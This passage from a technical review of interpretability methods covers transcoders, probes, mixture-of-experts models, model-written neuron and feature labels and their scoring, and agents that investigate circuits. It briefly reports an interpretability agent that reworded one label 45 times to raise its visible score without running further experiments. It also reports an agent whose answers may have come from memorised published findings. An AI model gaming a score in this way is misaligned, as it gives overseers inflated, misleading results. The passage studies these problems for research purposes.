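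*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a forum post on a one-week research project, tested a cross-layer transcoder on a toy model whose real circuit was known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of single-step ones. The usual penalty for active features can encourage this, because a transcoder that represents all three steps of a three-step calculation needs more active features than one that goes straight to the result. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, so it is unclear how often this happens in them. Still, the toy result shows that matching a model's outputs does not establish how the model produces them.

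Another difficulty is that some tools need many more parameters and much more computation for larger models. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. In these transcoders, each layer's features need connections to that layer's block and to every later one. A model with 26 layers has 351 such pairs, while the largest Gemma 3, with 62 layers, has 1,953, and its layers are also wider. The DeepMind team found ways to make the computation grow roughly in line with the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers.

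Anthropic's work on Haiku shows that a well-funded developer can pay for a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers can instead use a separate transcoder for each layer, or even the model's own neurons, and keep the rest of the method. If Cammarata is right about the neurons of models as large as Kimi K3, researchers could avoid much of the cost, though they would still need a way to explain attention.

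### Simpler tools on frontier models

Some tools that developers use to test frontier models are much simpler and do not require a dictionary of features. Examples include Anthropic's probe for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and its steering vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The compute these tools need hardly grows with the size of the model. A probe on a layer with 10,000 activations needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model that uses 30 billion parameters on each token needs about 30 billion. Running a hundred probes would therefore add very little compute. But a probe's success on a frontier model doesn't show that researchers can list the model's other concepts or trace how it uses them.

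### Mixture-of-experts layers

Frontier models often differ in architecture, as well as size, from the models on which researchers developed these tools. Many large models have *mixture-of-experts* layers. Such a layer replaces a single block of neurons with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a *router* that selects a few of them for each token. The model then needs less computation, because it doesn't use most of its parameters on any given token. According to Goodfire, these layers are one reason frontier models are harder to study.

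Autoencoders on the residual stream are the least affected by mixture-of-experts layers. Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 Thinking's activations after the layer had added its output to the stream, so the autoencoder didn't require information about which experts had produced that output. However, this also meant the autoencoder couldn't be used to identify what each expert did.

A transcoder's task is harder because it has to imitate the router as well as the experts. A small change in the input can make the router select a different expert, which can change the output abruptly. Researchers could hold the router's choices constant for each prompt, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the attention patterns. The graph would then show what the chosen experts contributed but not why the router chose them.

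Patching also becomes harder to interpret. Replacing one component's output may cause later routers to select different experts. The answer may then change because those experts do something unrelated, not because the patched component carried the relevant information.

There is also less data for each expert. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and uses eight of them per token. If the router chooses all experts equally often, each expert processes one token in 32, so a recording of 3 billion tokens contains about 94 million for each. An expert for a rare subject would process far fewer.

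None of this makes such models impossible to interpret. The Qwen model in which Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions is one of them. Their results are encouraging for labelling neurons, but don't settle how well transcoders or patching work on these models.

### Reasoning that takes thousands of steps

Most of these tools explain a single step. An attribution graph, for example, explains one output token, but a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers.

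The graphs quickly become unmanageable as the text gets longer. With a hundred active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 active features and up to 2 million possible connections between them. A 10,000-token text has a million active features and up to 500 billion possible connections. Pruning would remove most of these, but each pruned graph explains only one output token, so the researcher would first have to decide which of the 10,000 tokens to explain.

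Often there is no single right token to graph. Suppose an agent deletes a file it was told to keep. A graph for the token that names the file might show only that the model copied the name from a plan it had written 6,000 tokens earlier. Explaining the plan requires another graph, which may point to an even earlier misunderstanding. The links between these steps depend heavily on attention. Because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they can show that the model used the plan but not why it attended to that part of the text.

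Language models could help researchers choose which tokens to examine and read the resulting graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to automate some of this work. Its evidence comes from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and it doesn't claim that the method will work on long reasoning or larger models without adaptation. The method also doesn't yet account for attention.

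Probes are easier to use on long texts because a program can run one on every token. But a probe that wrongly fires on one token in a thousand would raise about ten false alarms in a 10,000-token text. Averaging the probe's scores over many tokens would reduce the false alarms, but it could hide a decision that takes only a few tokens.

Researchers can also change something partway through a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Goodfire has done this by steering Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, as it runs. But models usually choose each token partly at random, so one changed outcome is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20 per cent of runs, and steering with a certain feature raises this to 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level,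 a researcher would need about 290 runs with steering and 290 without. If each run continues for 10,000 tokens, the experiment takes nearly 6 million tokens to test one feature at one point in the reasoning. An AI assistant could set up the experiment and analyse the results, but the subject model would still have to generate every token.

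## How reliable model-written labels for neurons and features are

A researcher reading an attribution graph relies on a short label for each feature. When a dictionary has millions of features, a language model writes nearly all the labels, probably with a method derived from one that OpenAI published in May 2023.

### Explain, simulate, compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to test the labels, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and, for each neuron, took the 20 that activated it most, according to Atkinson and Feucht. GPT-4 received these passages, with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short label. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes a neuron labelled as firing on references to films, characters and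 entertainment.

GPT-4 then simulated the neuron's activations on some text from the label alone, and a program calculated the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

r = Σ(a − mean a)(s − mean s) / √[Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(s − mean s)²]

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the simulated ones are 0, 1, 9, 0, 0. Both have a mean of 2. Multiplying each token's two deviations from the mean and adding the products gives 52. The squared deviations sum to 48 for the real activations and 62 for the simulated ones, so the score is 52 / √(48 × 62), or about 0.95.

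That score is very high, given that the simulation missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron was active and predicted activity on a token where it was inactive. The largest activation dominates the calculation, so a label that accounts for it can be wrong about the rest without lowering the score much.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147, even though the test text included passages chosen because they strongly activated the neuron.

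The explainer's limits only partly account for the neurons' low scores. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and his colleagues also adjusted random directions in layer 10 until their labels scored well, and that these directions averaged 0.718. GPT-4 could therefore describe some directions in that layer much better than it described the neurons. But the team had optimised those directions for the score, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

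Labels scored higher when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised them, and when a more capable model wrote them. People still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, and OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

This last result is compatible with Cammarata's later view that bigger models have cleaner neurons, since the label of a neuron with one clear meaning can still score badly. The trend is clearer evidence of a weakness in the 2023 method than of unclear neurons in large models.

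### How a label that is too broad can pass

According to the 2023 paper's credits, Leo Gao, one of its authors, first noticed that the labels were too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains why the score didn't reveal this.

In their example, a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The scorer tests the label on ten passages, five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is

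1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

and the label will get a perfect score about 99.5 per cent of the time, although half of what it says is false.

A researcher could find the mistake by writing one sentence with "2001" in it. If they added random passages instead, they would need about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including "2001", and more than 900 million to test every neuron in GPT-2 XL this thoroughly.

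Huang and colleagues used this approach on 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The team also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fitted the label. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and removed bad ones.

The neurons were active on only 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their labels. Of the examples on which they were active, only 50 per cent fitted. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group of high-scoring labels, those with higher scores were no more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

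The team counted any activation above zero as active. If weak activations hardly matter, as the results of Tigges and colleagues suggest, the 50 per cent figure is arguably too low. But the same rule raised the 64 per cent figure, because even a faint response to a matching example counted in the label's favour.

Labels could also be vague. More than 30 per cent of all published labels contained the phrase "related to". One published label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both, so two people could agree with it and still expect different activations.

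### Whether the labelled neurons do what their labels suggest

Huang and colleagues also used a form of activation patching to test how the labelled neurons affect the model's output. For example, they would run GPT-2 XL on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but give the neurons labelled as responding to years the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on those neurons for the year in the prompt, it should answer 2001.

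In similar tests with numbers, verbs and places, changing groups of neurons chosen by their labels had about the same effect on most tasks as changing neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better.

One possible explanation is that single neurons are the wrong unit to study, since Huang's team found no task on which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the effects were much larger when the team chose neurons by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words and inactive elsewhere. The labels had failed to identify these influential neurons. Using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as picking neurons at random.

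These results are for GPT-4's labels of an old model's neurons, and the error rates don't apply to newer explainers or to sparse autoencoder features. Any test that compares the strongest activations with a few random passages has the same weakness as the score.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaced simulation with simpler questions about whether a feature is active. These questions cover most of what there is to predict, because a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on almost all text. The paper's software, Delphi, is now a common way to label features.

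In *detection*, the scorer is given a label and some short passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. This doesn't test whether the label identifies the specific words that activate the feature. If a feature is active on units of measurement in recipes, the label "recipes" could still score well.

In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer says whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. The label "recipes" would do badly, because the scorer couldn't use it to choose between "grams" and "flour". But fuzzing can miss mistakes about context. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers. The label "the word 'bank'" would pick out the right token every time. Detection would expose the mistake only if some of the comparison passages used "bank" in the financial sense.

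Using both detection and fuzzing catches more mistakes than using either alone. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as scorer and 100 passages per feature, detection costs $588 for 100,000 features and fuzzing $676, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs $200. Checking those labels with detection, the cheapest of these tests, would cost $5,880, about 30 times as much as writing them.

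The researchers also had people rate how well 81 labels described the text that activated the features. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These scores can show that one large set of labels is better than another, but they are a weak basis for trusting a particular label.

Embedding scoring, an even cheaper test, uses a small model to measure how similar a label is to the passages that activate the feature. It costs about $50 for 100,000 features, but its scores correlated only 0.32 with the human ratings.

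The choice of examples affects the labels as well as the tests. Labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and good at excluding text that didn't activate the feature, but they often failed on weaker activations. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more of the weaker ones, but some were too broad to be useful. A researcher may prefer labels based on the strongest activations when explaining one strong activation, but needs labels based on the full range to find every passage in which a concept appears.

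None of these tests covers a feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo's team found a feature with no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but turning it up made the model write words related to reputation. *Intervention scoring* tests labels that describe such effects. The subject model writes some text normally and some with the feature turned up, and the score is how much more likely the scorer finds the label after reading the altered text than after the normal text.

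Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on intervention scoring, so some features that look meaningless may only be hard to describe by their inputs. Intervention scoring doesn't test whether a label predicts when the feature is active. It can also be too easy, because if researchers turn a feature up so far that the model repeats one word, almost anyone could describe the effect. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same overall strength of effect.

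### Random networks can score almost as well

If labels describe what a network has learned, they should score much worse when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, fitted sparse autoencoders to both versions, and had a Llama model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

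In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Common measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations were also often similar. But the fuzzing scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave the trained model a new random input each time a token appeared, so that "Monday" had a different input at every occurrence.

That control suggests why the random networks did well. In an ordinary random network, "Monday" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers pass on a scrambled but fairly consistent version of it. An autoencoder can find a direction for "Monday", and the label "the word 'Monday'" will be accurate. So even a random network has some structure to find, and an accurate label doesn't show that the network has learned the concept.

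To distinguish the trained models from the random ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy. Entropy is zero if all the activation is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread equally over eight. It stayed low in the random models but increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas.

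Entropy can't replace the fuzzing score, because the control with random inputs also had high entropy. A feature that responds to eight ways of expressing regret and one that responds to eight arbitrary words can have the same entropy. A high score together with high entropy is better evidence of something learned than either alone.

The random versions of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained versions, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found for a one-layer model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for both random and trained networks, perhaps partly because the autoencoders grew too. Better label scores on a larger model therefore do not show that the model is easier to understand. The largest model in the study was still far smaller than a frontier model.

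The practical remedy is to run the whole procedure on a random version of the same model too and report both scores. This roughly doubles the compute needed, but it would expose claims that rest mainly on features for single words, which are probably the easiest features to label and the least useful for safety research.

### Agents that investigate one feature at a time

In the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the mistakes they had found in Delphi's labels, and published the results on the forum LessWrong.

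They examined Delphi's labels for 50 features of the small model Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 (38 per cent) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input to features that were better explained by their effect on the output. Three were unclear or too long, and only two were factually wrong.

The 38 per cent is therefore the share of labels that fell short of the researchers' own standards, not the share that were false. Those standards included brevity and a clear statement of scope. With only 50 features, the underlying share of substandard labels could plausibly be between 26 and 52 per cent.

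The agent could write sentences that should or shouldn't activate a feature, change one element of a sentence at a time, turn the feature up while the model wrote, and save notes. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. For 27 features, the researchers compared the agent's labels with Delphi's and with those of human experts, who could also test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic labels and scored all three sets.

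| Source of the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent's extra investigation did not improve labels on average, although it corrected some individual ones. For example, Delphi had labeled one feature as responding to the word "on", and the agent corrected this to television-related nouns.

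Part of the problem was that the agent could see its scores. On one feature, it tested four theories and then spent 45 attempts rewording its answer to gain 2 per cent, without running another experiment. It rarely tested what a feature did to the model's output, since doing so didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the best-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. This suggests that a score is less reliable for judging labels when it has also been used to choose them.

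Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report better results for their agent, InterpAgent. For each proposed label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and calculates seven measures from the results. It then revises the label based on the measures where the label scored worst. In one case, the first label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French in text about those topics. If several different labels do about equally well, it reports that the feature is polysemantic.

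In up to four rounds of revision, a revised label ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

These percentages may overstate the improvement, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good and their rankings were random, a revised label would come first 80 per cent of the time. Revised labels for the same feature tend to be similar, which lowers that figure, to 50 per cent if they are practically identical. The results are therefore compatible with a real improvement or with little or none. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original, on text the agent had never used.

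The agent's prompts can also fail to show that a label is too narrow. If the French feature responds to all informal French, every informal French prompt about troubleshooting will activate it as predicted. The mistake will appear only if the agent includes informal French about another subject, such as cooking, among the prompts it expects not to activate the feature.

### Why careful human labels scored worst

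Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that their experts' labels scored low because the experts wrote them for people to read and the scorer had trouble applying them. Two other studies are evidence against another possible explanation, that people are bad at labelling features. OpenAI found in 2023 that people did better than GPT-4, and Paulo and colleagues found that human labels scored about the same as those from Llama and Claude.

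One feature responds to "so far". The expert's label also listed "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. This label scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. If the expert was right about the other phrases, the worse label scored much higher. Omitting rare cases barely lowers a label's score if few of the test passages contain them, whereas extra detail gives the scorer more to misapply.

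Another expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5 per cent on detection. A scorer that had learned nothing from the label would have been right about half the time, so this one had probably misread the label in a consistent way.

In the table, the experts were only 1.6 points behind on embedding scores, which don't require a language model to follow the label, but about 20 points or more behind on both tests that do. This also hints that the experts had found the right subject and that the difficulty lay in applying their wording, though embedding scores are a crude measure.

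These results suggest that a label a person finds good can still get a low score from the scorer. The score may still be the right measure if the same scorer will later use the labels to search a dictionary. The comparison covers only 27 features, and the researchers themselves judged the human labels better, so it doesn't establish how often good labels score badly.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that many features have no good short description. Testing this requires a way to assess a feature without labelling it first. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show the judge five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. The judge never sees a label, so a bad label can't lower the result.

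The researchers themselves made the choices, and were correct 64 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent on the strongest activations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. About a third of the 105 features scored over 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. The features came from a very small model, with 135 million parameters, but the results support the suspicion that features vary a great deal and that better labels can't help with all of them.

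Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, higher than for any of the tests that use labels. A language model seems to be a better substitute for a human judge when both look directly at the passages. The test can't show that a feature reflects something the network learned, because four passages containing "Monday" and one without it would be easy to tell apart even if the network were random.

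### Sorting good labels from bad ones

The DECODE program is meant to find out how many labels are bad and why. People sort a few features, and a classifier extends their decisions to the rest. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers independently use it for about two hours each on the 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

According to the results, 45 to 51 per cent of the features were well explained. Another 43 to 46 per cent were active on text with no coherent pattern, which is a flaw in the autoencoder. In most of the remaining cases, the explainers missed a pattern. If these shares are right, better explainers would help with only a small part of the features that weren't well explained.

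The exact shares are open to doubt. Each expert inspected and assigned a final category to fewer than 110 features, and the classifier categorized nearly all the others. The program also marked features with low average scores as needing revision before anyone looked at them. Kim's team had chosen the default cut-off partly because it split the features into roughly equal groups, so the finding that about half were well explained may partly reflect that choice.

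The team checked the categories on the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. One of the researchers assigned the reference answers after reading the category and reasons that Claude Opus 4.8 suggested for each feature. The team measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights the five categories equally. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random guessing would score a little under 0.2.

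A version that used only the automatic scores got 0.36. It recognised 10 per cent of the features with no coherent pattern and classified 58 per cent of them as well explained. This is direct evidence that a judge can be much too lenient with bad features, at least with these scores and cut-offs. The experts identified 67 to 87 per cent of such features, but they also rejected more of the features that were well explained according to the reference answers. They scored 0.37 to 0.41 overall, hardly better than the automatic version.

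Combining all three experts raised the figure to 0.62, but the test included only features that one of the three had inspected. The result therefore measures their own judgement and doesn't show that a small team can sort a whole dictionary reasonably well. When the classifier sorted features that an expert had not inspected, the figure was between 0.23 and 0.29. The program deliberately shows people difficult features, so the classifier probably does better on the rest of the dictionary, but nobody has measured how much better.

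Agreement among the three explainers was of limited help because it can't expose a mistake they share, and it also influenced the experts. One expert read the agreed label, "missing", before looking at a feature's passages, found few that seemed to match, and rejected the label. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The other two experts formed their own view first, and Kim's team saw no such reversals from them. Systems that ask people to check a model's labels should therefore hide the labels until the person has written down what the passages have in common.

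Preparing the 233 reference answers took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. At that rate, one person would need about 560 hours to check all 16,384 features. Checking only the labels that a particular conclusion depends on is much more practical. An explanation of one incident that uses 30 features would need about an hour of checking, or three hours in total if three people judged each label separately.

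## How reliable agents that run their own circuit experiments are

An agent that labels a feature can compare its label with the feature's activations on new text. An explanation of what an attention head or a block of neurons does within a circuit is harder to check. A program can't easily score the statement "this head copies the name of the person who receives the gift", because it doesn't predict any particular activation. Two research groups have tried to measure how well agents explain circuits. One used published human findings as the correct answers, and the other used small networks built around known circuits.

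### Matching published research

For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and seven colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that other researchers had already analysed. Two, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, complete a sentence with the right name, as in the earlier example of Maria, Tom and the drink. The other four finish an acronym, give a war an end year later than its start year, identify an object's colour, and track which object is in which box.

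The agent studied one component at a time, starting from 20 prompts and some initial measurements. It didn't have to find the circuits itself. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments that might distinguish between them. It could examine where an attention head attends, patch activations, or use the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token. After the last round, it wrote a short description of the component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

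The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging about 14 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. The researchers compared it with a much simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results from the same tools and described the component in one pass. GPT-5, as the judge, matched each description to a role in the published analysis.

The agent and the single-pass system both often agreed with the human experts, though neither did so consistently. They did about equally well, so letting the agent design experiments didn't bring its answers noticeably closer to the published ones.

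The matching test is also lenient because the judge had to choose the closest published role. It could match a vague description correctly just because the other roles fitted even worse. For example, the circuit for war dates has only two published roles. Its eight attention heads find the start year, and its four blocks of neurons favour later years. An agent could score perfectly on this circuit with descriptions that only distinguished reading a year from comparing years.

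### Doubtful answers and missing credit

Some of the published answers are doubtful. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay's team ran the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them. The original label may still be reasonable for the sentences about giving that the earlier study examined, but it describes the head's general behaviour poorly.

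The box-tracking circuit in Meta's LLaMA-7B has a similar problem. Its published analysis puts 40 heads in a group called "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the relevant box and copy it to the end of the prompt. When Haklay's team tested these heads on 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time. One head did so in 90 per cent of examples and another in 2 per cent, so a single description is unlikely to fit the whole group. An agent that correctly reported these differences could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

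The scoring also gives no credit for good research. One head in GPT-2 Small copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent tested this head on sentences in which a company sends something instead of a person, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The single-pass system couldn't have run this test. If the agent is right, its finding adds to the published account, but the judge would have matched its description to the same role without it.

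Unsupported claims can go unnoticed for the same reason. In its final report on that head, the agent wrote that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested. A judge that only checks whether the description matches a published role need not penalise the remark.

### Findings the agent already knew

An agent might also match a published finding by recalling it. Haklay's team asked Claude, with no tools or web access, what it knew about the sentence-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small. Claude's answer, as printed in the paper, assigned 16 of the circuit's 18 heads to their published roles and wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled part of the circuit but made more mistakes.

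This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. Neither system reproduced the findings perfectly, even though Claude had memorised nearly all of them.

Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but its guess at how such a circuit would work resembled the published account. It suggested that some heads would link each object to its box, and that later heads would look up the right box and copy the object. It is fine for an agent to start with a good guess and then test it, but if it can score well by guessing, a high score is weak evidence that it learned anything from the experiments.

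To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with a shuffled copy:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At noise level α = 0 the agent sees the real results, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled ones. The team tested seven levels, with three runs at each. Noise made little difference below 0.7. Above that, both the agent and the single-pass system became much less accurate, so they can't have been relying on memory alone.

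The effect may be small at lower noise levels because Claude filled the gaps from memory, or because it recovered the real pattern despite the noise. The second explanation is quite plausible. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the correct name in a 15-token prompt and spreads the rest evenly. Shuffling moves that peak to a random token in each prompt. Even at α = 0.7, attention averaged over many prompts would be about 0.29 for the correct name and 0.05 for each other token, so a careful reader who had never heard of the circuit could still see the pattern.

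Memory may also have helped the agent when the results were clear, despite the fall above 0.7. Researchers could test whether the agent relies on memory or evidence by giving it accurate results from one head under another head's number. It would describe the head whose number it sees if it relies on memory, or the head that produced the results if it relies on evidence.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

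Published answers are unreliable for checking an agent's work, so Haklay's team proposed a check that doesn't use them. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The researchers could therefore test an agent's grouping by swapping the weights of heads it had put together.

An attention head has two parts. One determines which tokens the head attends to (KQ, for "key" and "query"), and the other determines what information it copies from them (OV, for "output" and "value"). The team swapped each part separately and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

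dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ by comparing each with the average of the two. It is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model gives "Maria" a probability of 0.9 and "Tom" 0.1, and swapping the KQ parts changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The square root of the JSD is then about 0.25, using natural logarithms. If swapping the OV parts changes nothing, the distance between the two heads is half of that, about 0.13.

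The team measured these distances on 40 examples of each task and used them to calculate a *silhouette score* for each way of grouping the heads. Each head's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The grouping's score is the average over all heads. It is close to 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and negative if many heads are closer to another group than to their own.

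The table shows average scores for five of the six circuits. The last column gives the rank correlation, across the systems' runs, between the silhouette score and agreement with the experts' groups.

| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent | Single pass | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
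| Sentence completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on every circuit, but on average they were never better than the experts'. They did worst on box tracking, which has the largest circuit and the largest subject model. Scores varied a lot between runs, and the agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts'. A researcher could therefore run an agent several times and keep the highest-scoring grouping.

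That would be a poor strategy for the circuit in Pythia-160M, where the score had almost no relation to expert agreement. The experts may have grouped those heads badly, or the swap test may not work well there. Group size may also be a reason, since four of the experts' seven groups contain only one head. A group of one has no internal distances to measure, so the score contains little information about those four.

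The swap test can also make unimportant heads look similar. If neither of two heads has much effect on the answer, swapping them will change little, even if they do different things. The test can also miss heads that do the same job. If they are in distant layers, they may receive their information in different forms, so neither would work in the other's place.

Most importantly, the test checks only how an agent groups attention heads, not how it describes them. An agent that grouped the heads correctly would get the same score even if it described all of them incorrectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* presents the method as a proof of concept, which seems right.

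### Circuits built from known programs

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) avoided most of these problems by using small networks with known circuits. Other researchers had written 84 short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, converted them into neural networks, and retrained the networks so that their weights looked more natural but each part kept its original job. Khan and colleagues used the programs to write a correct description of each of the 163 components.

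One network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "c, x, a", it returns 0, ½ and ⅓. A block of neurons in its first layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages these values.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, then proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention such as patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, with a limit of three attempts in total. It then gives the component one of five role tags, writes a description of it, and works out what the whole network does. The team ran HyVE with four language models.

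| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models graded the descriptions and the accounts of the task. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two grades, which agreed well with human ratings on a small sample.

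The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule would be right 64 per cent of the time without any experiments. Under this rule, every attention head gets the tag for combining information from several positions into a summary, which is correct for 32 of the 43 heads. Every block of neurons gets the tag for transforming each position separately, which is correct for 72 of the 120 blocks. By that standard, Qwen learned very little about the components' roles, and the best model beat the rule by 15 percentage points.

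An agent's account of the whole task is also weak evidence that it understood the circuit. HyVE receives examples of each network's inputs and outputs, with instructions to trust them over what it finds inside the network if the two conflict. A model that is good at puzzles could often work out the task from the examples alone. The quality of the descriptions is therefore the best of the three measures, and no model scored above 0.59 on it.

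### Where the experiments go wrong

Khan and colleagues looked more closely at 17 components to find where HyVE fails. With GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini, 94 per cent of the agent's first hypotheses followed fully from what it had observed. With Qwen, only 41 per cent did, because it often added details for which it had no evidence.

More of the failures came from the tests. Two people graded each plan from 0 to 2 on whether it would test the hypothesis, and the team kept the lower grade. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The graders often disagreed, so the smaller differences may mean little, but some plans had clear flaws. In one network that detects spam words, the agent guessed that a block of neurons collects information from earlier tokens. Its plan would have shown whether the block matters, but not whether it uses earlier tokens.

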